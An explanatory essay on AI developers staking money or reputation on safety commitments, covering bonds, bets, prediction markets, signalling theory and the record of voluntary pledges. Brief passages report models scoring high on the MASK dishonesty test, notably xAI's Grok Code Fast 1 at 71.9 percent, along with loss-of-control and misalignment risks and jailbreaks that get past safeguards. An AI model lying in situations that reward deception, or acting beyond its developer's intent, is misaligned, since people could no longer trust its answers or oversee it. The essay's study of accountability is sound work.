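# AI developers betting on their own safety commitments

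## What it means for an AI developer to bet on its own safety

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly promise to test those systems, secure them, or withhold them if they turn out to be dangerous. An AI developer bets on its own safety when it stakes money or its reputation on keeping such a promise, and loses that stake if it fails. Economists call this a commitment device, an arrangement people use to penalize or prevent their own future breach of a promise. For example, a smoker might give a friend $500 and get it back only after three months without a cigarette.

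Suppose that in March a developer hands $100 million to an escrow agent, a neutral firm that holds money for other parties. The agreement covers the developer's next flagship model and runs to the end of the year. If an outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous capabilities before its public release, the agent returns the money on 31 December. If the developer releases the model without this test, the agent pays the whole sum to a hospital. If the developer releases no flagship model that year, it also gets its money back, because it promised only to have the model tested before any release.

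The *promise*, or safety commitment, is the developer's public statement that it will or won't take a specified action to reduce risk, in this case that it won't release a flagship model without outside testing. The *milestone* is the dated, checkable condition that determines who gets the money, and it is usually narrower than the promise. A developer could give the evaluator only two days with the model and still meet the milestone above, though few people would think it had kept the spirit of its promise. The *stake* is what the developer loses if it misses the milestone, here $100 million. The *counterparty* is whoever receives the stake, here the hospital. The *judge* decides whether the developer met the milestone. The escrow agent could be the judge if the milestone requires only a signed and dated test report, but a vaguer milestone would need a judge with technical knowledge and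 no interest in the outcome.

### Why a plain promise may not be enough

It costs a developer almost nothing to promise in March that it will have a model tested by outsiders. By September, a rival may be about to release a better model while the test still needs six weeks, and the developer loses customers every week it waits. A developer that made the promise sincerely would now lose a lot of revenue by keeping it. Outsiders could not have known in March which developers would accept that loss, because the sincere and insincere ones had published nearly the same promise.

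The Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, warned in a 2024 primer on AI commitments that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited similar competitive pressure in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models outpaced its safety measures. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

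Anthropic's argument concerned safety as well as lost sales. If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the company wrote in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An escrow agent has no way of telling whether that argument is right. If it is, breaking a promise to pause can be the safer course, and Anthropic would have lost its stake for a change of mind that its leaders had good reason for. If the argument is wrong, or merely convenient, losing the stake would have been the intended penalty for breaking the promise.

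Concern for its reputation already gives a developer some reason to keep its safety commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender would lose by backing down from, whether politically, reputationally or financially, and it includes public commitments to test AI models. By that definition, even a plain promise puts something at stake. With a deposit, though, the developer fixes the size of the loss in advance and someone else holds the money.

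### What developers promise

Many of the promises a developer could bet on are in frontier safety frameworks, where developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

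Most of these frameworks are built around if-then commitments. A Carnegie Endowment primer describes the form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if the safeguards need more time. In the primer's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

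Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed that line, because the test would involve making and releasing the weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as exam-style biology questions. Anyone judging a bet on this commitment would therefore have to decide what "substantial" and "reliably" mean based on indirect evidence.

Promises of action are much easier to judge. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that on 3 December 2026 the White House announced an agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December. A judge can check whether a company has hired an auditor by that day. But the agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs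 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the deadline and still have no audit a year later. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A judge would probably struggle to rule against a company that missed this date, because the company could say it had aimed to meet it.

A promise of a result is a different sort of gamble, because a developer can work hard and honestly and still miss. In February 2026 Anthropic set a research goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for discovering such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the company's chances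 of success as "moderate confidence". Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic wrote the goal, did the work and made the comparison, which is normal for a research target but would be unacceptable in a bet. Betting money on such a goal would also penalise bad luck, not only bad faith, so a developer would be tempted to pick an easier one.

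Then there are promises to pause. Meta wrote in its framework that if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Google DeepMind's wording, in the version that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, left more room: the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols". METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. (Anthropic was in both counts and has since rewritten its policy.)

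Developers can soften a pause promise so that they don't have to pause alone. The Carnegie Endowment describes an "escape clause" that releases a developer if someone outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, suggests that a lab should commit to taking a burdensome step if it is assured that all the other frontier labs will take it too. Both ideas make the promise easier to keep, but whoever judges a bet on it must also determine what rival companies are doing in private.

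Frameworks change often, too. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July of that year. Such frequent changes may be sensible in a field that moves this fast, but a bet has to be tied to the wording on the day of the deposit, or the developer can avoid losing by editing the milestone. The law only partly solves this problem. These frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the developer still chooses most of what goes in it.

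### Four arrangements that look alike

People use "bet", "bond" and "insurance" loosely for any scheme in which an AI company has money at risk, but the three differ in who pays whom. The table uses the March promise again, with invented sums.

| Arrangement | Who pays in at the start | When things go well | When things go badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet with a counterparty | Developer puts up $100 million, a sceptic $25 million | Developer takes both sums and is $25 million ahead | Sceptic takes both sums and is $100 million ahead |
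| Forfeitable bond | Developer deposits $100 million with a third party | Developer gets its $100 million back | Third party pays the $100 million to the named recipient |
| Trade on a prediction market | Developer buys 125 million "yes" contracts at 80 cents, for $100 million; other traders pay $25 million for the "no" side | Developer collects $125 million | Holders of "no" contracts collect $125 million |
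| Insurance | Developer pays a premium to an insurer | Insurer keeps the premium | After a covered loss, insurer pays the developer or the people harmed |

A bet needs an opponent who will take the other side at some odds, and the odds carry information. A developer that cares only about the money breaks even on the terms in the table if its chance of keeping the promise is 80 percent, since 0.8 × $25 million equals 0.2 × $100 million. By accepting them it tells everyone that it rates its chances at least that high. (This means less than it would at a racetrack, because the developer largely decides for itself whether the test takes place.)

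When a developer posts a forfeitable bond, no one bets against it. At best, the developer gets its money back but loses what the money might have earned elsewhere, so it has no reason to post a bond unless it wants to bind itself or expects people to believe it afterwards. The hypothetical at the beginning was a bond in this sense. Finance also uses the word "bond" differently, which causes much confusion here. Buyers of a catastrophe bond lend money at a high interest rate and absorb the losses if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that AI developers could sponsor such bonds, which would cover their losses rather than put their own money at stake.

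In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens, so they can read a price of 80 cents as a probability of about 80 percent. The developer's gains and losses in the table match those of the private bet to the dollar, but here the developer can sell its contracts the next morning. The purchase therefore commits it to very little unless it promises to hold the contracts until the market settles.

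A developer that buys insurance pays first, and the insurer pays later if there is a loss. The insurer usually pays for harm rather than for a broken promise, and either can occur without the other. Some insurance schemes would put developers' own money at risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards and review incidents. The members of a mutual own it and share its losses, so each company would have a reason to worry if the others were careless.

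### Betting on success and betting on failure

Suppose that in September the developer works out that it would gain $60 million by releasing its model without waiting for the test. With no stake, and leaving aside its reputation, it would profit from breaking its promise. With the $100 million bond, breaking the promise would leave it $40 million worse off, so it waits. The "yes" contracts give it a slightly stronger incentive to wait. It has already spent the purchase price, so in September it is choosing between receiving $125 million if it tests and nothing if it doesn't.

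Suppose the developer instead spends $25 million on 125 million "no" contracts at 20 cents each, which pay out $125 million if it releases the model untested. It now has a reason to skip the test even without pressure from a rival, and even if skipping it would cost up to $125 million in lost customers or fines. The milestone, the judge and the market are unchanged, but the bet now rewards the developer for breaking its promise.

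A developer can also offset its bond by betting against its own promise. After publicly posting the $100 million bond, it could quietly buy 100 million "no" contracts for $20 million. If it then broke the promise and released the model untested, it would forfeit $100 million to the hospital and collect $100 million from the market. Its net loss would be $20 million, though anyone who knew only about the bond would think it stood to lose $100 million. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a developer has at stake unless they also know its other positions.

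Companies can have honest reasons to hold something that pays out when they fail, and the usual example is insurance. It protects the developer, and the people it might harm, from a loss that would otherwise ruin them. It also weakens the developer's incentive to take care, so insurers use deductibles, inspections and higher premiums for careless customers. A forfeitable bond doesn't need these measures, but it compensates the victims of an accident only if they are its named recipients.

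### Whether any developer has done this

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an AI developer putting up a forfeitable stake on a safety promise. A private deposit might exist, but it would do little to make the promise believable, since a stake can only persuade people who know about it.

The White House accord behind the auditor deadlines comes fairly close to a bet in form. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called it "morally binding" when the companies signed it in September 2026, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord has a promise and, since December, dated milestones. Its judges are auditors the companies hire and committees of the companies' own boards. It has no counterparty, and a company that misses a date loses only some goodwill.

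AI companies have offered or considered other payments that resemble a stake. In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders for each flaw they find, but it is buying information and pays whether or not it has broken a promise. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, proposed a Windfall Clause under which AI labs would pledge money in the event of extreme profits, and presented it as a credible way for labs to show commitment to the common good. A lab that made such profits would owe the money however careless it had been.

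Anthropic has recently accepted a real cost without staking anything. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last six weeks, and Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks without a new flagship product probably costs more than most bonds anyone would ask for. But Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory progress, and it would not owe anyone a payment if it released the model early.

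## How a stake makes a promise believable

A stake can make a developer's promise more believable in two ways. It can change the developer's behaviour, because breaking the promise now costs money. It can also reveal the developer's intentions, because a company that expects to break its promise has good reason not to put up the money. These effects require stakes of different sizes, so a stake that achieves one may not achieve the other.

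### Binding oneself

Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American officials needed the Soviet Union to believe that they would risk nuclear war to defend an ally. The economist Thomas Schelling's general answer was that people can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of their own freedom to choose. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory.

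Suppose a used car is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would take anything above $15,000. The buyer signs an enforceable contract to pay a neighbour $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000 for the car. At a price of $17,000, the car would cost her $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to her, so the seller can believe her when she refuses to go that high. Lecture slides on Schelling from the University of Helsinki (2005) list using a third party, such as this neighbour, first among the ways to bind oneself.

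A weakness of this contract is that the neighbour gets nothing if the buyer sticks to $16,000. If the seller holds out for $17,000, the neighbour would gladly take $100 to cancel it. A forfeitable bond has the same problem. The hospital in the March example receives nothing if the developer has its model tested, so in September it might accept $5 million to waive its claim to the $100 million, and the developer would pay that to release early. A seller or a member of the public who foresees this renegotiation won't trust the stake much. The bond therefore needs a recipient that has no power to waive the claim, or one that would rather see the promise kept than have the money.

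*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how ancient Greek states sometimes exchanged hostages to back their peace agreements during the Peloponnesian Wars. Each side gave its hostages to the enemy it had promised not to attack, and that enemy presumably preferred peace to killing them.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public statement that voters at home will punish them for going back on, or they can sink costs, for example by paying up front to mobilise troops. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars had often confused commitment with signalling until then. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more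 likely. But Fearon noted that the model's reasoning against bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

### Four kinds of cost

A sender incurs Fearon's sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later. It incurs the costs of tied hands later, and only if it backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that this leaves out two combinations. A sender can commit itself to costs that it will incur later whatever it does, which Quek calls installment costs. It can also incur costs now and recover some or all of them by following through, which he calls reducible costs. For instance, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but will suffer less if it goes to war.

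A refundable deposit is a reducible cost, because the developer pays it up front and gets it back if it keeps its promise. A contract to pay a penalty later would instead tie the developer's hands, because the developer would pay only if it broke the promise. Its reputation already ties its hands to some extent.

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. The table gives the average ratings, along with examples from a 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that applied Quek's scheme to AI.

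| Kind of cost | Example from AI | Rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Building large testing facilities | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Publicly committing to test models | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Verifying AI systems year after year | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Investing in more interpretable models | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

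A low cost made the threat more believable only if it was reducible, and even a high installment cost had no statistically significant effect. This is encouraging for bonds, because the reducible cost that Quek's participants read about was very close to one. Country X had paid 2 or 10, and would get the same amount back if it did what it said.

These numbers support only cautious conclusions. The four ratings for cases where X had nothing at risk range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have affected people's judgments quite a lot. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. The participants were also judging a threat of war between imaginary countries, which is quite different from a company's promise to test its software.

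CSET's example of a reducible cost, investment in interpretable models (ones whose workings people can inspect), is less closely tied to keeping a promise than a deposit is. The investment might pay for itself even if the developer broke all its safety commitments. The report also discussed two real signals from 2023. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable one, and the report counted the lost revenue as an installment cost. OpenAI published a long document on the risks of GPT-4, but according to the report, the earlier release of ChatGPT, which set off a rush among its competitors, had drowned out the message. A developer that posts a bond on one promise could likewise undo the good impression through its other actions.

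### The stake that changes behaviour

Suppose a developer has promised an outside test, and waiting for the results would cost it $2 billion in lost business. Call this cost *c*. (It needn't come from delay. In September 2026 Anthropic was trying to ease some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models because customers complained about how often the models refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).)

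If the developer skips the test, it loses its stake only if someone finds out and the judge rules against it. Let *p* be the chance of this, *S* the stake, and *R* the damage to the developer's reputation from being caught. Skipping the test then costs it *p*(*S* + *R*) on average. A developer that cares only about money keeps its promise if

*c* < *p*(*S* + *R*).

If *p* is 0.5 and *R* is $0.3 billion, a developer with no stake expects to lose $0.15 billion by breaking its promise and to save $2 billion, so it breaks the promise. Keeping the promise becomes the better choice only if *S* + *R* is more than $4 billion, which means a stake above $3.7 billion. The stake has to be much larger than the cost of the test because a developer that breaks its promise would lose the stake only half the time.

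These figures are invented, and *R* in particular is very hard to estimate, but the formula shows that the required stake depends heavily on the chance of detection. If outsiders had a 90 percent chance of catching a breach, a stake of just over $1.9 billion would be enough. At 10 percent, the stake would have to exceed $19.7 billion. A developer that wants to be believed may therefore find it cheaper to let an auditor see its release records than to raise its stake.

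A stake can work even if it is tiny beside the developer's total value, because the developer weighs it against the gain from breaking this one promise. A parking fine can likewise deter a millionaire if the alternative is a short walk. It is therefore misleading to object, as is common, that a bond of $3.7 billion is less than 1 percent of the value of a $500 billion company. The gain can grow with the company, though. If the developer would lose its lead over competitors by waiting, and 5 percent of its value as a result, then *c* is $25 billion and the stake has to exceed $49.7 billion.

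Patell and Guest (2026) met the same difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative ideas was to put money or other assets in escrow. They warned that a sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that such AI had made much richer, and suggested that the deposit could grow along with the economy. A developer could do something similar by staking its own shares, which rise in value as the company does.

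The developer also has to be able to pay. Shareholders in a company with limited liability can lose only what they invested. If a developer has $1 billion left and signs a contract to pay a $3.7 billion penalty, it is risking only $1 billion. Such a developer may also be the most tempted to rush out a model, because its owners have little left to lose and a success could save the company.

A deposit solves this, since the money has already left the company, but tying up billions of dollars is expensive. If the developer could earn 10 percentage points a year more by investing the money in its business than the deposit earns, a $3.7 billion deposit costs it $370 million a year even if it keeps its promise. Rich companies can afford this more easily than poor ones, whatever their views on safety.

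Patell and Guest add that a country could wait until it got its deposit back and break its commitment the next day. They propose staking something the owner can use in the meantime. The United States could house AI chips in a place it doesn't control and run them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. A developer could let a third party house some of its chips on similar terms, which would also avoid most of the cost of leaving money idle.

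### The stake that reveals intentions

Outsiders usually don't know what a promise will cost the company that makes it. Suppose keeping it costs $0.5 billion for a careful developer that already runs good tests, and $2 billion for a careless one. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a statement of ethical commitment can't signal ethical intent by itself, because it carries information only if companies that make such statements behave differently from those that don't.

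Suppose too that being believed is worth $0.8 billion to either developer, because it brings customers, recruits and easier relations with regulators. Developers do seem to care about being believed. According to Fortune (2024), Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the CSET report came out, said the report's kinder treatment of Anthropic enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The careful developer gains $0.3 billion by signing and keeping the promise. The careless one would lose $1.2 billion that way, so it will sign only if it plans to cheat. If it cheats, it gains $0.8 billion from being believed and expects to lose *p*(*S* + *R*). With the same *p* and *R* as before, the expected loss equals the gain at a stake of $1.3 billion, because *S* + *R* is then $1.6 billion and half of that is $0.8 billion. If the stake is any larger, the careless developer won't sign.

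| Stake | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below $0.7 billion | Signs, then breaks the promise | Signs, then breaks the promise |
| $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion | Signs and keeps the promise | Signs, then breaks the promise |
| $1.3 billion to $3.7 billion | Signs and keeps the promise | Doesn't sign |
| Above $3.7 billion | Signs and keeps the promise | Doesn't sign, but would keep the promise if it had to sign |

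(The top two rows assume that outsiders believe anyone who signs, which they would probably stop doing after a few broken promises.)

A stake of $1.3 billion is enough to keep the careless developer from signing, but making it comply once it has signed takes $3.7 billion. Before signing, the expected penalty has to outweigh only the $0.8 billion the developer would gain from being believed. After signing, the developer already has that benefit, and the expected penalty has to outweigh the $2 billion it would save by skipping the test.

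A voluntary stake is therefore better at distinguishing careful developers from careless ones than at making careless ones careful. No stake of any size would persuade this careless developer to volunteer, because keeping the promise would cost it more than it would gain from being believed. A regulator or a very large customer might insist that it sign, and would then have to ask for the larger sum.

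Another reason to ask for more than $1.3 billion is that careful developers can change. At that stake, a developer will keep its promise only until that costs more than $0.8 billion, and a strong product from a rival could easily push the cost that high. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that market pressure would help decide how long OpenAI's safety pause in the summer of 2026 lasted. Patell and Guest make a related point about governments, whose leaders get replaced or change their minds. A $3.7 billion stake would hold the developer to its promise until the cost reached $2 billion.

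A large gift to charity wouldn't work as a substitute for a stake. If a developer gave away $0.6 billion when it made its promise, instead of staking money, a later breach would cost it only the expected $0.15 billion in reputation. Either developer would come out slightly ahead by making the gift, being believed, and breaking the promise. At $0.7 billion, neither would make the gift. Patell and Guest similarly conclude that an aggressive state will match any sum a peaceful one is willing to burn, because it has at least as much to gain from being trusted.

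### Wrong rulings and mistaken promises

Judges make mistakes, and a developer that kept its promise might still lose its stake. If the chance of this is *q*, keeping the promise costs *c* plus *q*(*S* + *R*), and the condition for good behaviour becomes

*c* < (*p* − *q*)(*S* + *R*).

If the judge has a 10% chance of ruling against an honest developer (*q* = 0.1), the stake needed to make the careless developer comply rises from $3.7 billion to $4.7 billion. If the judge is as likely to rule against an honest developer as against a cheat (*p* = *q*), no stake gives any developer a reason to comply.

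The effect on signing is worse, because the careful developer has only $0.3 billion to gain. When *q* is 0.1, it refuses any stake above $2.7 billion. A stake between $1.3 billion and $2.7 billion still deters only the careless developer, but that range shrinks as the judge gets less reliable and disappears when *q* reaches about 0.19. Beyond that point, any stake that deters the careless developer also deters the careful one. Raising the stake to make up for a poor judge would give the careful developer even more reason to refuse.

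A developer can also lose its stake because the promise itself turns out to be a bad idea. Reiter argues that governments mostly avoid tying their hands for this reason. They leave themselves ways out of their commitments so that they can stay out of the wrong war, and he thinks Schelling's account of the Cold War overstates how often they tied their hands. AI developers seem to want ways out as well. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 policy in effect let it release models it considered dangerous if competitors had already released comparably risky ones.

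Suppose the careful developer sees a 10 percent chance that it will have to break its promise openly, for good reasons. With a $3.7 billion bond, it expects this possibility to lose it $0.4 billion, including damage to its reputation, and save it $0.05 billion in testing costs. The net loss of about $0.35 billion exceeds the $0.3 billion it would otherwise gain by signing, so it won't sign. It would still sign a $1.3 billion bond.

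Reiter's objection has less force against a bond than against a nuclear commitment, because a developer can always forfeit the money if its leaders believe that keeping the promise would be a disaster. It would be fairer to let someone release the developer without charge, but this is hard to arrange. If the recipient is barred from waiving its claim so that the developer can't pay it $5 million to do so, it also can't waive the claim for a good reason. An independent panel could have that power instead, but the developer would then have a strong incentive to invent a convincing excuse.

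### When rivals are racing

Competition makes promises harder to keep, and developers compete harder when they don't believe each other's promises. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that without credible signals, developers will cut more corners for fear that others will take advantage of them. A stake might help if rivals find it credible, since each would have less reason to rush.

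*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a race between two AI developers that lasts about 100 rounds. In each round, a safe developer pays 1 and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. They share an income of 4 per round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

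With these numbers, developers choose safety on their own if the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent. Below about 33 percent, they earn more if both are unsafe. In between, they would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. The thresholds are high because the model includes only the developers' own earnings. If it also included harm to the public, safety would be worth choosing at much lower risks.

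Han and colleagues then let the developers agree to be safe before they start. The agreement binds only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it gets slowed down, either by its partner or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to sign goes unpunished. When partners do the punishing, there are five strategies:

- Sign, stay safe if the other signs too, and punish it if it cheats.
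- Sign and stay safe on the same terms, but leave the punishing to others.
- Sign and cheat.
- Refuse to sign, and develop unsafely in the open.
- Refuse to sign, but stay safe anyway.

In the simulation, 100 developers tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most. Signing and punishing came to dominate in the lower part of the middle range of risk, where developers needed a push towards safety. At higher risks, most developers stayed safe without signing anything. At low risks, most refused to sign and openly took risks, which was the best result in the model. When Han and colleagues removed the option to sign and punished all unsafe work alike, the punishment could suppress risk-taking at low risks too.

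Signing can spread because developers that sign race safely only against others that have signed. They race unsafely against a developer that refuses, so refusing brings no head start. But cheats could survive if punishing them was inefficient, for example when it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that a partner always notices a breach. Its penalty is lost speed, which matters more in a race than money does. Forfeiting $1 billion would slow a developer only if it would otherwise have spent the money on chips or staff.

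Developers could build the same condition into a bond, so that each stake binds only if the rivals sign too. Suppose $1.6 billion of the careless developer's $2 billion cost is business it would lose to a rival that didn't wait. If the rival has to wait as well, keeping the promise costs only $0.4 billion, and the stake needed to make the developer comply falls from $3.7 billion to $0.5 billion. This helps even if only some rivals sign. If those that sign would have taken three-quarters of the lost business, the cost is $0.8 billion and the stake needed is $1.3 billion.

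However, a conditional stake reveals less about the developer. Once keeping the promise costs a careless developer only $0.4 billion, it may gladly sign, and signing no longer distinguishes it from a careful one. It could also offer to sign because it expects some rival to refuse, and get credit for the offer without risking anything. According to the software agency NineTwoThree, Anthropic said in 2026 that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The offer may well be sincere, but an insincere developer could have made it without giving anything up until the others accepted.

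If they did accept, each would need a way to check on the others. In an open letter in the summer of 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, including tools for this kind of checking (Willison, 2026).

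## The record of AI safety pledges backed only by reputation

As far as outsiders know, no AI developer has ever staked money on a safety commitment. In the earlier formula, *S* has been zero, so the expected penalty for breaking a commitment has been only *p* × *R*, the chance of getting caught times the damage to the developer's reputation. Developers have made enough promises on these terms since 2023 to give a rough idea of how well that penalty deters them from breaking their word.

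### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to run a model. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

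In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, Google at 77 percent and Microsoft at 73 percent. Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

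These figures measure whether companies published proof of keeping their promises, not how often they broke them. A company got a point if the researchers found a company document showing that it had done what the indicator described. A zero means they found no public proof, though the company may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security might not want to describe it to potential thieves. These reasons are less convincing for the eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because an unpublicized bounty won't attract many reports.

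Some scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

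Suppose each company had staked $1 million on each indicator. If the companies had to prove that they kept their promises, the average one would have lost $14 million of its $30 million. If an accuser had to prove a breach, most would have lost far less, because an outsider can rarely show that a company has no internal programme for catching disloyal employees. The judges would also have disagreed about whether some promises were kept. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 before discussing them. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since the White House text doesn't specify how much a company must do to count as "advancing privacy".

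The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. A company will probably keep a promise to carry on as before, but that is little evidence of what it would do if a promise went against its business interests.

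### Ignored, reinterpreted or impossible to check

A breach is much easier to prove if the promise includes a number. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made such a promise in 2025, after a slow start. In Seoul in May 2024, it had agreed to publish a frontier safety framework. The draft that xAI (2025) produced the following February had placeholders such as "X%" where the limits should have been. xAI promised an updated version within three months and took six. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a public safety report (Fortune, 2025), although it had also agreed in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments.

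In its finished framework, dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) required a model to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK before deployment. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutrally posed question with its answer to the same question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The limit was lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation. xAI wrote that the model was for "agentic coding applications", in which a model writes and runs code with little supervision, and that it didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. xAI concluded that the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns". It added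 that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas with dangerous uses.

That could be a fair view of the risk, but it doesn't excuse breaking the promise, because xAI had set its limit for "system deployment" and hadn't exempted programming models. The view of the risk is also open to doubt. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own. Gallagher was discussing the findings of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. A judge wouldn't have needed to settle this argument to find that xAI had ignored its own rule, because the limit was 50 percent and the score was 71.9.

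According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent and just passed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the company was using "a modified version" of the test by April 2026, so newer scores may not be comparable with the old limit. The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) dropped the limit, one of the clearest milestones in the industry, after ten months at most. Its passage on loss of control gives no test and no number. xAI says it will release a model only if it has determined that the risks are "acceptable".

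OpenAI's disputed case was about how to interpret a sentence. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

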